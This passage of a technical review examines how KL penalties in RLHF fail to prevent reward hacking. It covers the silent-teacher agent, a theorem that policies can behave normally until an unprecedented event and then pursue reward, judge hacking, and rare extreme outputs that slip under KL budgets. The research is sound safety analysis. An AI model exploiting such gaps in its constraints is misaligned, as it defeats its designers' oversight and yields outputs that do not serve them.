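Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent moved further from human behavior than from the reference model. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If the true rate is lower, an agent that always stays silent diverges from real teachers by more than 10 nats, even if its divergence from the reference model is within the 10-nat budget.

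This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted real conversations, and the 10-nat agents were not always silent. If 90% of an agent's episodes were repeatedly silent, people would have to behave that way in fewer than about one in 96,000 conversations for the bound to guarantee a divergence above 10 nats. If only half the episodes were, the threshold would be one in 1.9 billion. Mixtral was also trained on many kinds of documents, which may include blank worksheets and templates where speaker labels follow one another with nothing in between. The probability it gives to silence could therefore be roughly right for its training text but too high for teachers.

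The argument depends on the fact that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if the agent is close to the model and the model is close to people, the agent can't be very far from people. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, even for a single yes-or-no choice (a Bernoulli distribution). Suppose people take some action one time in a million, the reference model takes it one time in a hundred, and the policy always takes it. Then

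- KL(policy‖reference) = log 100 = 4.6 nats
- KL(reference‖people) = 0.08 nats
- KL(policy‖people) = log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats

so the direct divergence is almost three times the sum of the two steps. If people never take the action, the direct divergence is infinite, while the policy's divergence from the reference is still 4.6 nats.

Pretraining does little to correct this kind of error. A language model learns by minimizing the divergence of its data from its predictions, KL(people‖reference), which is only 0.01 nats in this example. The model overestimates the action's probability ten-thousandfold, but this barely affects its training loss because it misplaces only 1% of the total probability. A policy that seeks out the action can then take it routinely.

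In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared the paper's result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where a small change to a picture fools a classifier. The commenter wondered whether it would help to check that the text looks normal at several scales, such as token by token and in a high-level summary. Summarizing two sets of texts in the same way can never increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality), so an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral is still within 10 nats when both sets of conversations are summarized. A check on summaries could catch the silence only if it had a tighter limit or used summaries of real conversations as the reference.

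### The price of simple behavior in a new situation

For their main theorem, Cohen and colleagues use a much more careful imitator than Mixtral as the reference model, a predictor based on Solomonoff induction and trained on people's actions. Solomonoff induction treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the data so far, and its forecast is the weighted average of theirs.

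The theorem concerns what happens after an unprecedented event E. Let U be any computable measure of what the agent wants, such as its total reward, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. For any target below the best achievable value of U, as the predictor itself estimates it, there is a policy that beats the target and whose divergence from the predictor, over the whole remaining lifetime, is at most about

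Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits,

where c is a number that encodes how good a policy to look for, and d is a constant that depends on the programming language. One bit is 0.69 nats.

Let s be any program the predictor considers that imitates people. The proof constructs a new program, s′, that runs s until E happens and then pursues U almost optimally. Besides s, the new program needs only descriptions of E and U, the number c and some fixed code to join the parts, so it is at most Δ bits longer than s. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights.

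When E does happen, the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking actions. Writing π_U for the policy that takes these actions, for any sequence of later actions y,

π_ref(y) ≥ 2^−Δ π_U(y)

and taking logarithms shows that the log-ratio of π_U is never more than Δ bits. If the extra code came to 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats would be enough for the agent to follow π_U for the rest of its existence. Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a realistic goal and event, and it could well be hundreds of bits or more.

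An agent that can wait can imitate the reference model without using any of its KL budget until an unprecedented event occurs. More training data leaves fewer events unprecedented, so the simplest remaining one takes longer to describe. But reaching time step T is always unprecedented, and some very large values of T, such as 10^100, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

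This is a serious problem for treating the KL penalty as a novelty detector. A novelty detector should lead to more caution in unfamiliar situations. But in those situations a Bayesian reference model's predictions of human behavior become more uncertain and spread probability over more kinds of behavior, which lowers the KL penalty for behaving unlike people. If the environment produces the unfamiliar event, the event itself adds nothing to the divergence, just as an unfamiliar prompt adds nothing.

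KL divergence may still be better than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues also analyze a cap on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Under this cap, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability, since any policy that might take one would have infinite divergence.

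### What the experiment supports

The theorem's application to agents rests on several claims. An imitator must give some probability to things people would never do, because it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. Policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, and an imitator tends to leave more probability on simple behavior, especially in new situations.

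The silent teacher result supports the claim about amplification quite directly and shows that a policy can maintain a simple pattern while using little of its KL budget. It does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple. Cohen and colleagues point out that silence was probably optimal for their reward, but would have been just as simple if it had earned nothing. The experiment also did not include an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is only loosely comparable to Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues state that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to validate the theory directly.

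The theorem also does not imply that an imitator is dangerous by itself. A reference model that gives silence a probability of one in 22,000 will rarely produce it when sampled directly. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation without reinforcement learning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behavior, and explain why they think each is wrong. Their position is compatible with the theorem because the failure requires an optimizer that searches for behavior the imitator has not ruled out.

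### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had developed for a different purpose. It ranks its hypotheses about the people it imitates by how much weight the evidence gives them. A hypothesis stays in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it:

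π_pess(a) = min over the top set of ν(a).

If the hypotheses disagree, these minimum values add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.002, 0.0004 and one in a billion. Their average is 0.0008, so a policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 7.1 nats from an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Averaging keeps this divergence within log 3 nats of its value under the most permissive hypothesis. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum probability instead, so the policy's divergence from it is 20.7 nats, the same as under the strictest hypothesis.

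The guarantee follows in two steps. Let μ be the correct hypothesis about the people, w its initial weight, and δ an acceptable risk of failure. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, μ never leaves the top set. As long as it stays there, the minimum can't exceed μ's own probability for any action, so for every policy

KL(π‖π_pess) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people, which closes the gap that the silent teacher exploited. The imitator gives zero probability to any action people would never take, so no finite KL budget allows such an action. The imitator also becomes stricter in unfamiliar situations, where its hypotheses are likely to disagree, as a novelty detector should.

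Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the imitator with a toy travel agency whose three clients have fixed but unknown tastes in restaurants. There were 531,441 hypotheses, each of which set 12 probabilities to one third, two thirds or 1, and α was 10^−14. At step 1,000, the probability of one recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the hypotheses in the top set. The imitator used 0.11, although the best-supported hypothesis gave 0.22. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left because of bad recommendations.

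They also proved that requests for help become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of possible actions, then the expected value of Σ_t θ_t³ over infinite time is at most

A α^−3 (24/w + 12).

This statement concerns the very long run. In the travel agency example, with equal initial weights, the bound is about 2 × 10^50, far more than the number of steps, so it doesn't explain why 487 requests were enough.

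The bigger difficulty is that the guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be among those the imitator considers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and they have no general method for estimating it. When Cohen and colleagues proposed using the imitator with language models, nobody knew how to build a tractable version, so they could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be progress towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where catastrophic outcomes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

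Even a perfect version of this approach might limit what an agent can do. One commenter on the LessWrong page objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do. Another replied that wherever we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. In a further reply, someone disagreed, arguing that a person might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps nobody would have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the objection, and expect their approach to give decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

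A simple calculation supports the objection. If a chess program always plays a move that people would choose 10% of the time, its divergence from human play after 40 moves is 92 nats. A 20-nat budget would rule this out, although the same budget was enough for the teacher to stay silent for most of a conversation.

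## Learned reward models and the distance at which they fail

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the designers' purpose. A limit on KL divergence helps prevent it only if the reward model makes larger errors as the policy moves away from the reference model. Researchers can test this as they would test any novelty detector, by using the KL divergence as the score and measuring how well it predicts when the reward model becomes inaccurate. Human judgments are expensive, so most of these experiments use a larger model in place of people.

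### Gold reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. A smaller model's score served as the proxy reward, the measurable score that training uses in place of what the designers want. Gao and colleagues then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores as KL divergence grew.

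The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. They described the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)
- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed it with n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

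Under the first formula, gold reward peaks at d* = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd*. If u = d/d*, the gain at d is u(1 − log u) times the peak gain, whatever the values of a and b.

| KL divergence relative to its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| Ten times | −48% |

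The peak is fairly broad, so a KL limit that is wrong by a factor of two loses at most 8% of the possible gain. The formula is less reliable near zero, where it implies an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

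Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward error that matter for the novelty reading. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. With equal variances for noise and gold reward, half of every proxy gain is real. This happens even on familiar text, but the gold reward never falls. (Heavy-tailed errors can behave differently.)

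Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs that leave the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This explanation supports the novelty reading, but they inferred it from the shape of the curve and did not measure how unfamiliar the outputs were.

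### The peak moves

In these runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew steadily during training, so within one run it orders the checkpoints no better than a count of training steps. A more demanding test is whether the same KL threshold works across runs.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. They point out that a change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, which moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same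 KL.

The amount of preference data matters too, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats,

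gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The budget limits the gain because a policy with K nats of divergence can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0, and the t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. At most, a policy can pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

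If every response is relevant (p = 1), the useful budget is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the budget. If only 1% of responses are relevant, the budget for 300,000 comparisons is 8.7 nats. These figures are only illustrative, because this calculation assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize. The bound also implies that the gold reward plateaus beyond the useful budget. It falls only if the reward model's scores for unseen responses are wrong rather than merely uninformative.

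Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold reward that best-of-n sampling can reach depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used up to 8,192 samples for best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

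A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments used best-of-n sampling instead of training policies, and 8,192 samples allow only about 8 nats of KL, so they provide little evidence about the much larger divergences that reinforcement learning can reach. But if the result extends that far, a fixed KL threshold cannot suit every reward model. The KL divergence depends only on the policy and the reference model, so it is the same whether the reward model learned from 600 comparisons or 300,000.

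### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the gold reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slowed the growth in KL even without an explicit penalty.

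A commenter on the LessWrong page *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* had expected, with good reason, that the penalty and early stopping would have different effects. A policy that fully optimizes the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, since any policy with the same divergence and a higher proxy reward would score better. Stopping a run early doesn't guarantee this. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. Two policies with the same divergence could therefore differ in reward-model error, and the error was larger in the policy trained with the penalty.

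If the penalty works like early stopping, it helps only when it stops the policy near the peak, and that depends on β. Suppose the reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), which shifts the average reward by σ²/β and gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ² / (2β²).

With σ = 1, a β of 0.1 allows 50 nats and a β of 0.01 allows 5,000. Stopping at 10 nats would require a β of about 0.22. Real rewards do not follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, and few runs reach the optimum, but the calculation shows how weak a penalty can be at common settings.

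### Two sweeps of β from 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied the KL penalty with a language model as the judge. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored answers from 0 to 9. To make the judge, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 164,000 of these scores to predict the score without first reasoning in text. They then used the judge's scores as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B.

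The judge's agreement with the gold standard on held-out answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But policies trained against judges of this kind with no KL penalty eventually received poor gold scores, even as the judges gave them nearly the maximum. Liu and colleagues saw similar reward hacking with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Across their experiments with non-reasoning judges, larger judges delayed the decline in gold scores and raised their peak but did not prevent the hacking.

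Their training algorithm, GRPO, may have weakened the penalty. It divides rewards by their standard deviation among outputs for the same prompt, so a penalty weight of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 standard deviations per nat. If the standard deviation is one point, the penalty is 0.1 points per nat. It shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the judge, falling to 0.01 points per nat once the outputs all score close to 9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues report the rewards from the sweep but not the KL divergences, so it is hard to tell whether the policies hacked the judge while staying close to the reference model or the penalty failed to keep them close.

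Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Their baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then declined. By the end of training, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 21.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 15.7% before reinforcement learning.

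Ono and colleagues also tracked the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs, which is close to a direct test of the novelty reading. Accuracy fell as KL divergence grew, approaching the 50% expected from guessing, so KL divergence is informative about the reward model's reliability within a run. However, a second training method, designed to discount doubtful rewards, kept accuracy around 60% and above the baseline's at every KL divergence, so the same KL value indicated different reliability depending on how the policy had reached it.

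### When the penalty makes a large difference

The best evidence for the penalty comes from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They also used Pythia 1B and Reddit summaries, and trained four policies with PPO. Two used an ordinary reward model and two used a pessimistic one, which they had trained further to avoid overrating outputs. A separate language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

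| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The starting policy won 25.6% of the time, so with the ordinary reward model, training with the penalty improved the summaries considerably, but training without it made them far worse.

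Early stopping can reconcile this with Gao and colleagues' result. They compared runs at the same KL divergence, while the two policies trained on the ordinary reward model ended 183 nats apart. If win rates follow the formula for reinforcement learning, the starting policy and these two endpoints determine a and b. The resulting curve peaks at 13.5 nats with a win rate of 40.4%, so the penalized policy would have stopped close to the peak, and the unpenalized one would have ended at about 14 times that divergence. Two endpoints can't test a formula with two constants, and the final win rates don't show whether the unpenalized policy ever reached that peak. But the numbers are compatible with a penalty that acts only as early stopping.

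The sweep by Liu and colleagues fits this account if all their KL weights were too small to stop the policy before the peak. A larger weight might then have prevented the hacking, but it might also have prevented most of the improvement, as happened when Yoon and colleagues raised β to 0.05. The baseline policy that Ono and colleagues trained went past the peak with a β of 0.01.

However, early stopping does not explain all of the findings. Even if stopped at its peak, the baseline would have had a lower gold reward than Ono and colleagues' second method had at the end of training. The curve relating gold reward to KL divergence can itself change with the reward model or the way training uses it.

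### Good policies far from the reference model

The pessimistic reward model shows how the penalty can raise false alarms. Without a penalty, the policy trained on it ended 114 nats from the reference model and was about as good as the best policy near the reference model, yet a KL limit of 20 nats would have ruled it out. Adding the penalty reduced the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The curve fitted to the ordinary reward model's endpoints would predict a win rate of about 23% at 114 nats, below the starting policy's.

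Xu, Kang and colleagues built the pessimistic reward model by training it against its own favorite outputs. At each step, the method samples several summaries from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the current reward model r scores highest. It then adjusts r to reduce

(average r of the selected summaries − average r of a reference policy's summaries) + c × (error on the human preference data),

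where c is a positive constant. The first part lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model prefers to ordinary ones. The second keeps those scores high when the human preferences support them. If a strange summary scores well only because the data don't cover anything like it, lowering its score adds little error. The pessimism is therefore in the reward, and it applies to outputs that the preference data fail to support, whether or not they are probable under the reference model.

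The method also helped when best-of-n sampling replaced reinforcement learning, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the unpenalized policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. However, the experiments used a small model and short tasks, and the differences from the strongest alternatives were small. Xu, Kang and colleagues also prove their guarantee only for policies that the preference data cover well enough, so a good policy beyond the data could still get too low a score.

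Developers can avoid false alarms in another way, by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum with the same reward model. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β)

where π_0 is the original reference model. This is exactly the policy that a single round would give with β divided by k. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the penalty relative to the original model, even though β stays the same. With normally distributed rewards, the square roots of the divergences add up, so ten rounds of 2 nats each put the policy 200 nats from where it started. The penalty in the last round measures only the latest 2 nats.

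A reset makes more sense if developers also collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. The current policy is then a better guide to where the reward model has been checked. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Dividing a total distance d into k rounds gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

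At the distance where a single round of training would reach its peak, splitting the same distance into four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. Gao et al. did not test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The calculation also assumes that the reward model is refitted on new labels each round. Without new labels, resetting the KL penalty's reference policy only lets the policy go further along the same curve.

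### Measuring novelty through the reward model

KL divergence does not use the reward model's training data or internal features, but several alternatives use one or the other. Ono and colleagues compared some of them in the same setup. The table gives the percentage of outputs that beat a reference answer under the gold standard, for Reddit summaries and for AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions.

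| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
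| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The researchers developed SignCert-PO themselves. They had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code. They also chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which developers without a gold standard can't do. Some results come from a single run.

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which Dai and others proposed in 2025, steers the policy away from outputs that the training data do not cover. This is close to what a KL penalty should do under the novelty reading. On summaries, BSPO nearly doubled the baseline's win rate with Pythia 1B and was the best method with the smaller Qwen model, but it did worse than the baseline with both larger models. On AlpacaFarm, it did slightly better than the baseline, but both policies ended up worse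 than before reinforcement learning.

An ensemble, which treats disagreement between several reward models as a sign of unfamiliar text, gave the worst result in the table on Pythia 1B. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles failed because every member had learned to reward the same misleading feature. Averaging five Glow models failed similarly on images because all five gave pictures of house numbers a high likelihood.

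Other methods use the reward model's latent space, the internal features from which it computes a score. InfoRM, proposed by Miao and others in 2024, trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, which limits how much those features can retain about the text. AdvPO, also from 2024, estimates the uncertainty of a score from the features and the reward model's training data, then trains the policy on a pessimistic version of the reward. It beat the baseline in five of the six tests, though the margin was very small on summaries with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

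SignCert-PO needs neither the training data nor a second reward model. Dr.GRPO samples several outputs for a prompt and computes each one's advantage A, its reward minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction. The reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights, and h̄ is the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that can reverse the sign is

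Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

because a change of length ε can alter the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, with ε set from the values of Δ in the current batch. If ε is 0.1, an output with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2 has a Δ of 0.25, and its advantage shrinks to 60% of its size. Another output with the same advantage and a distance of 10 has a Δ of 0.05, so its multiplier is −1 and training makes it less likely instead of more.

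This discounts each output's reward separately when the reward is high and the output's features are unusual for the prompt. A KL penalty can't make that distinction at its optimum, because two outputs with the same reward for the same prompt have the same log-ratio there. Ono and colleagues found that outputs with a larger Δ were more likely to have the same sign under the gold reward model. But the distance is only relative to the other outputs in the group, so if the whole group has moved into unfamiliar text, h̄ moves with it and the distances can stay small. SignCert-PO also did not replace the KL penalty, since at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with SignCert-PO as well.

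## Rare outputs with extreme rewards

Because the KL divergence is an average, a policy can produce a wildly improbable output at little cost if it does so rarely. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that, in a share α of cases, it emits one particular string that has probability q under the reference model. If q is much smaller than α, the divergence is about

α log(α/q)

less a correction of roughly α. The table gives the exact values for a string with a surprisal of 100 nats, which the reference model would in practice never produce.

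| Share of outputs, α | KL divergence (nats) | Divergence divided by α |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.67 | 96.7 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 94.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.092 | 92.1 |

Emitting this string once in every thousand answers adds less than 0.1 nat to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, compared with the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their tighter setting.

The last column shows that the penalty per use hardly changes as the string becomes rarer. A string with an extra reward of A raises the average reward by αA, so the benefit also shrinks in proportion to use. At β = 0.1, using this string 0.1% of the time increases the penalized reward only if A is above 9.2. Rare departures are therefore a danger when an output's reward can be large compared with its surprisal.

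### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the reward model's error. Let q_t be the probability that an output of the reference model gets a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if

e^(at) q_t → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

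In other words, −log q_t, the surprisal of a reward above t, grows more slowly than t. If q_t is 1/t³, for example, the surprisal is 3 log t. For light-tailed rewards it grows faster, in proportion to t for an exponential distribution and roughly as t²/2 for a standard normal one.

Their main theorem states that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with average reward above M and KL divergence below ε. To construct this policy, the proof shifts the rewards to have mean zero and takes a number c and a threshold t larger than c. The policy raises the probability of rewards above t from q_t to c/t, and leaves the relative proportions of outputs within each side of the threshold unchanged.

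The average reward is now at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs each score more than t. The divergence is exactly the lower bound for moving probability into a set of outputs, with c/t as the set's new share and q_t as its old one. Its main term is at most

(c/t) × (−log q_t).

Because the tails are heavy, for any a > 0, −log q_t is smaller than a·t once t is large enough, so this term falls below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the average reward stays near or above c.

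The table shows the construction with c = 10 for three reward distributions. Every policy gains at least about 10 in average reward.

| Threshold t | Share above t | KL if q_t = 1/t³ | KL if q_t = e^(−t) | KL for a standard normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

With the heavy-tailed reward, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. With the normal reward it requires more, and the way to gain 10 with the least KL divergence is to shift the whole distribution, which takes 50 nats.

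The result also applies to language models because the only randomness in producing text comes from the policy's own sampling, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A new policy can therefore reweight the original policy's texts by their reward alone, and the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a policy with vanishing KL divergence can't raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if the true utility V is light-tailed and the error X is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

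### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training leads to them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the factor Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and the objective can increase without bound. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty both the reward and the divergence grow, in which case true utility might grow as well.

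They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL, or a β that developers adjust to reach a target. Consider a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. Suppose it hacks 1% of the time for a reward of 1,000,000, so that hacking contributes 10,000 to the average. More extreme hacks use more of the KL cap, so the policy has to diverge less elsewhere. Hacking a tenth less often would lower the average reward by 1,000, while giving up an improvement in ordinary answers might lower it by only 5. The policy therefore gets a higher proxy reward by giving up the quality. This is an informal argument about a toy model, and they present the outcome as likely, not proven.

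The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as best-of-n sampling does, and the proxy's error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected outputs returns to the reference model's average, because almost every output that passes does so through a huge error, and passing is then almost no evidence of quality.

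Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case by limiting how much a rare output can add to the average. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an output produced 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001. But bounding also discards information about extreme outcomes, which matters where outcomes are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. A trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

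### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The reason is fairly clear when the tails are light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every β. That policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference model, the factors act separately, so the distribution of V changes just as it would with an error-free reward. Selecting for the error adds to the KL divergence but does not lower the true utility reached at a given β.

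Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The reward is right on average at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet selecting for a very high proxy reward selects almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, because a normal variable with the larger variance reaches extreme values far more often. (They give the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, because outputs with V near 1 need the least error to pass the threshold, but in either case it does not grow.)

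Real reward models probably have dependent errors of this kind. If a reward model overrates length, its errors will concentrate in long answers, and we have no reason to expect those answers to be otherwise as good as others.

### Gibberish that costs too much

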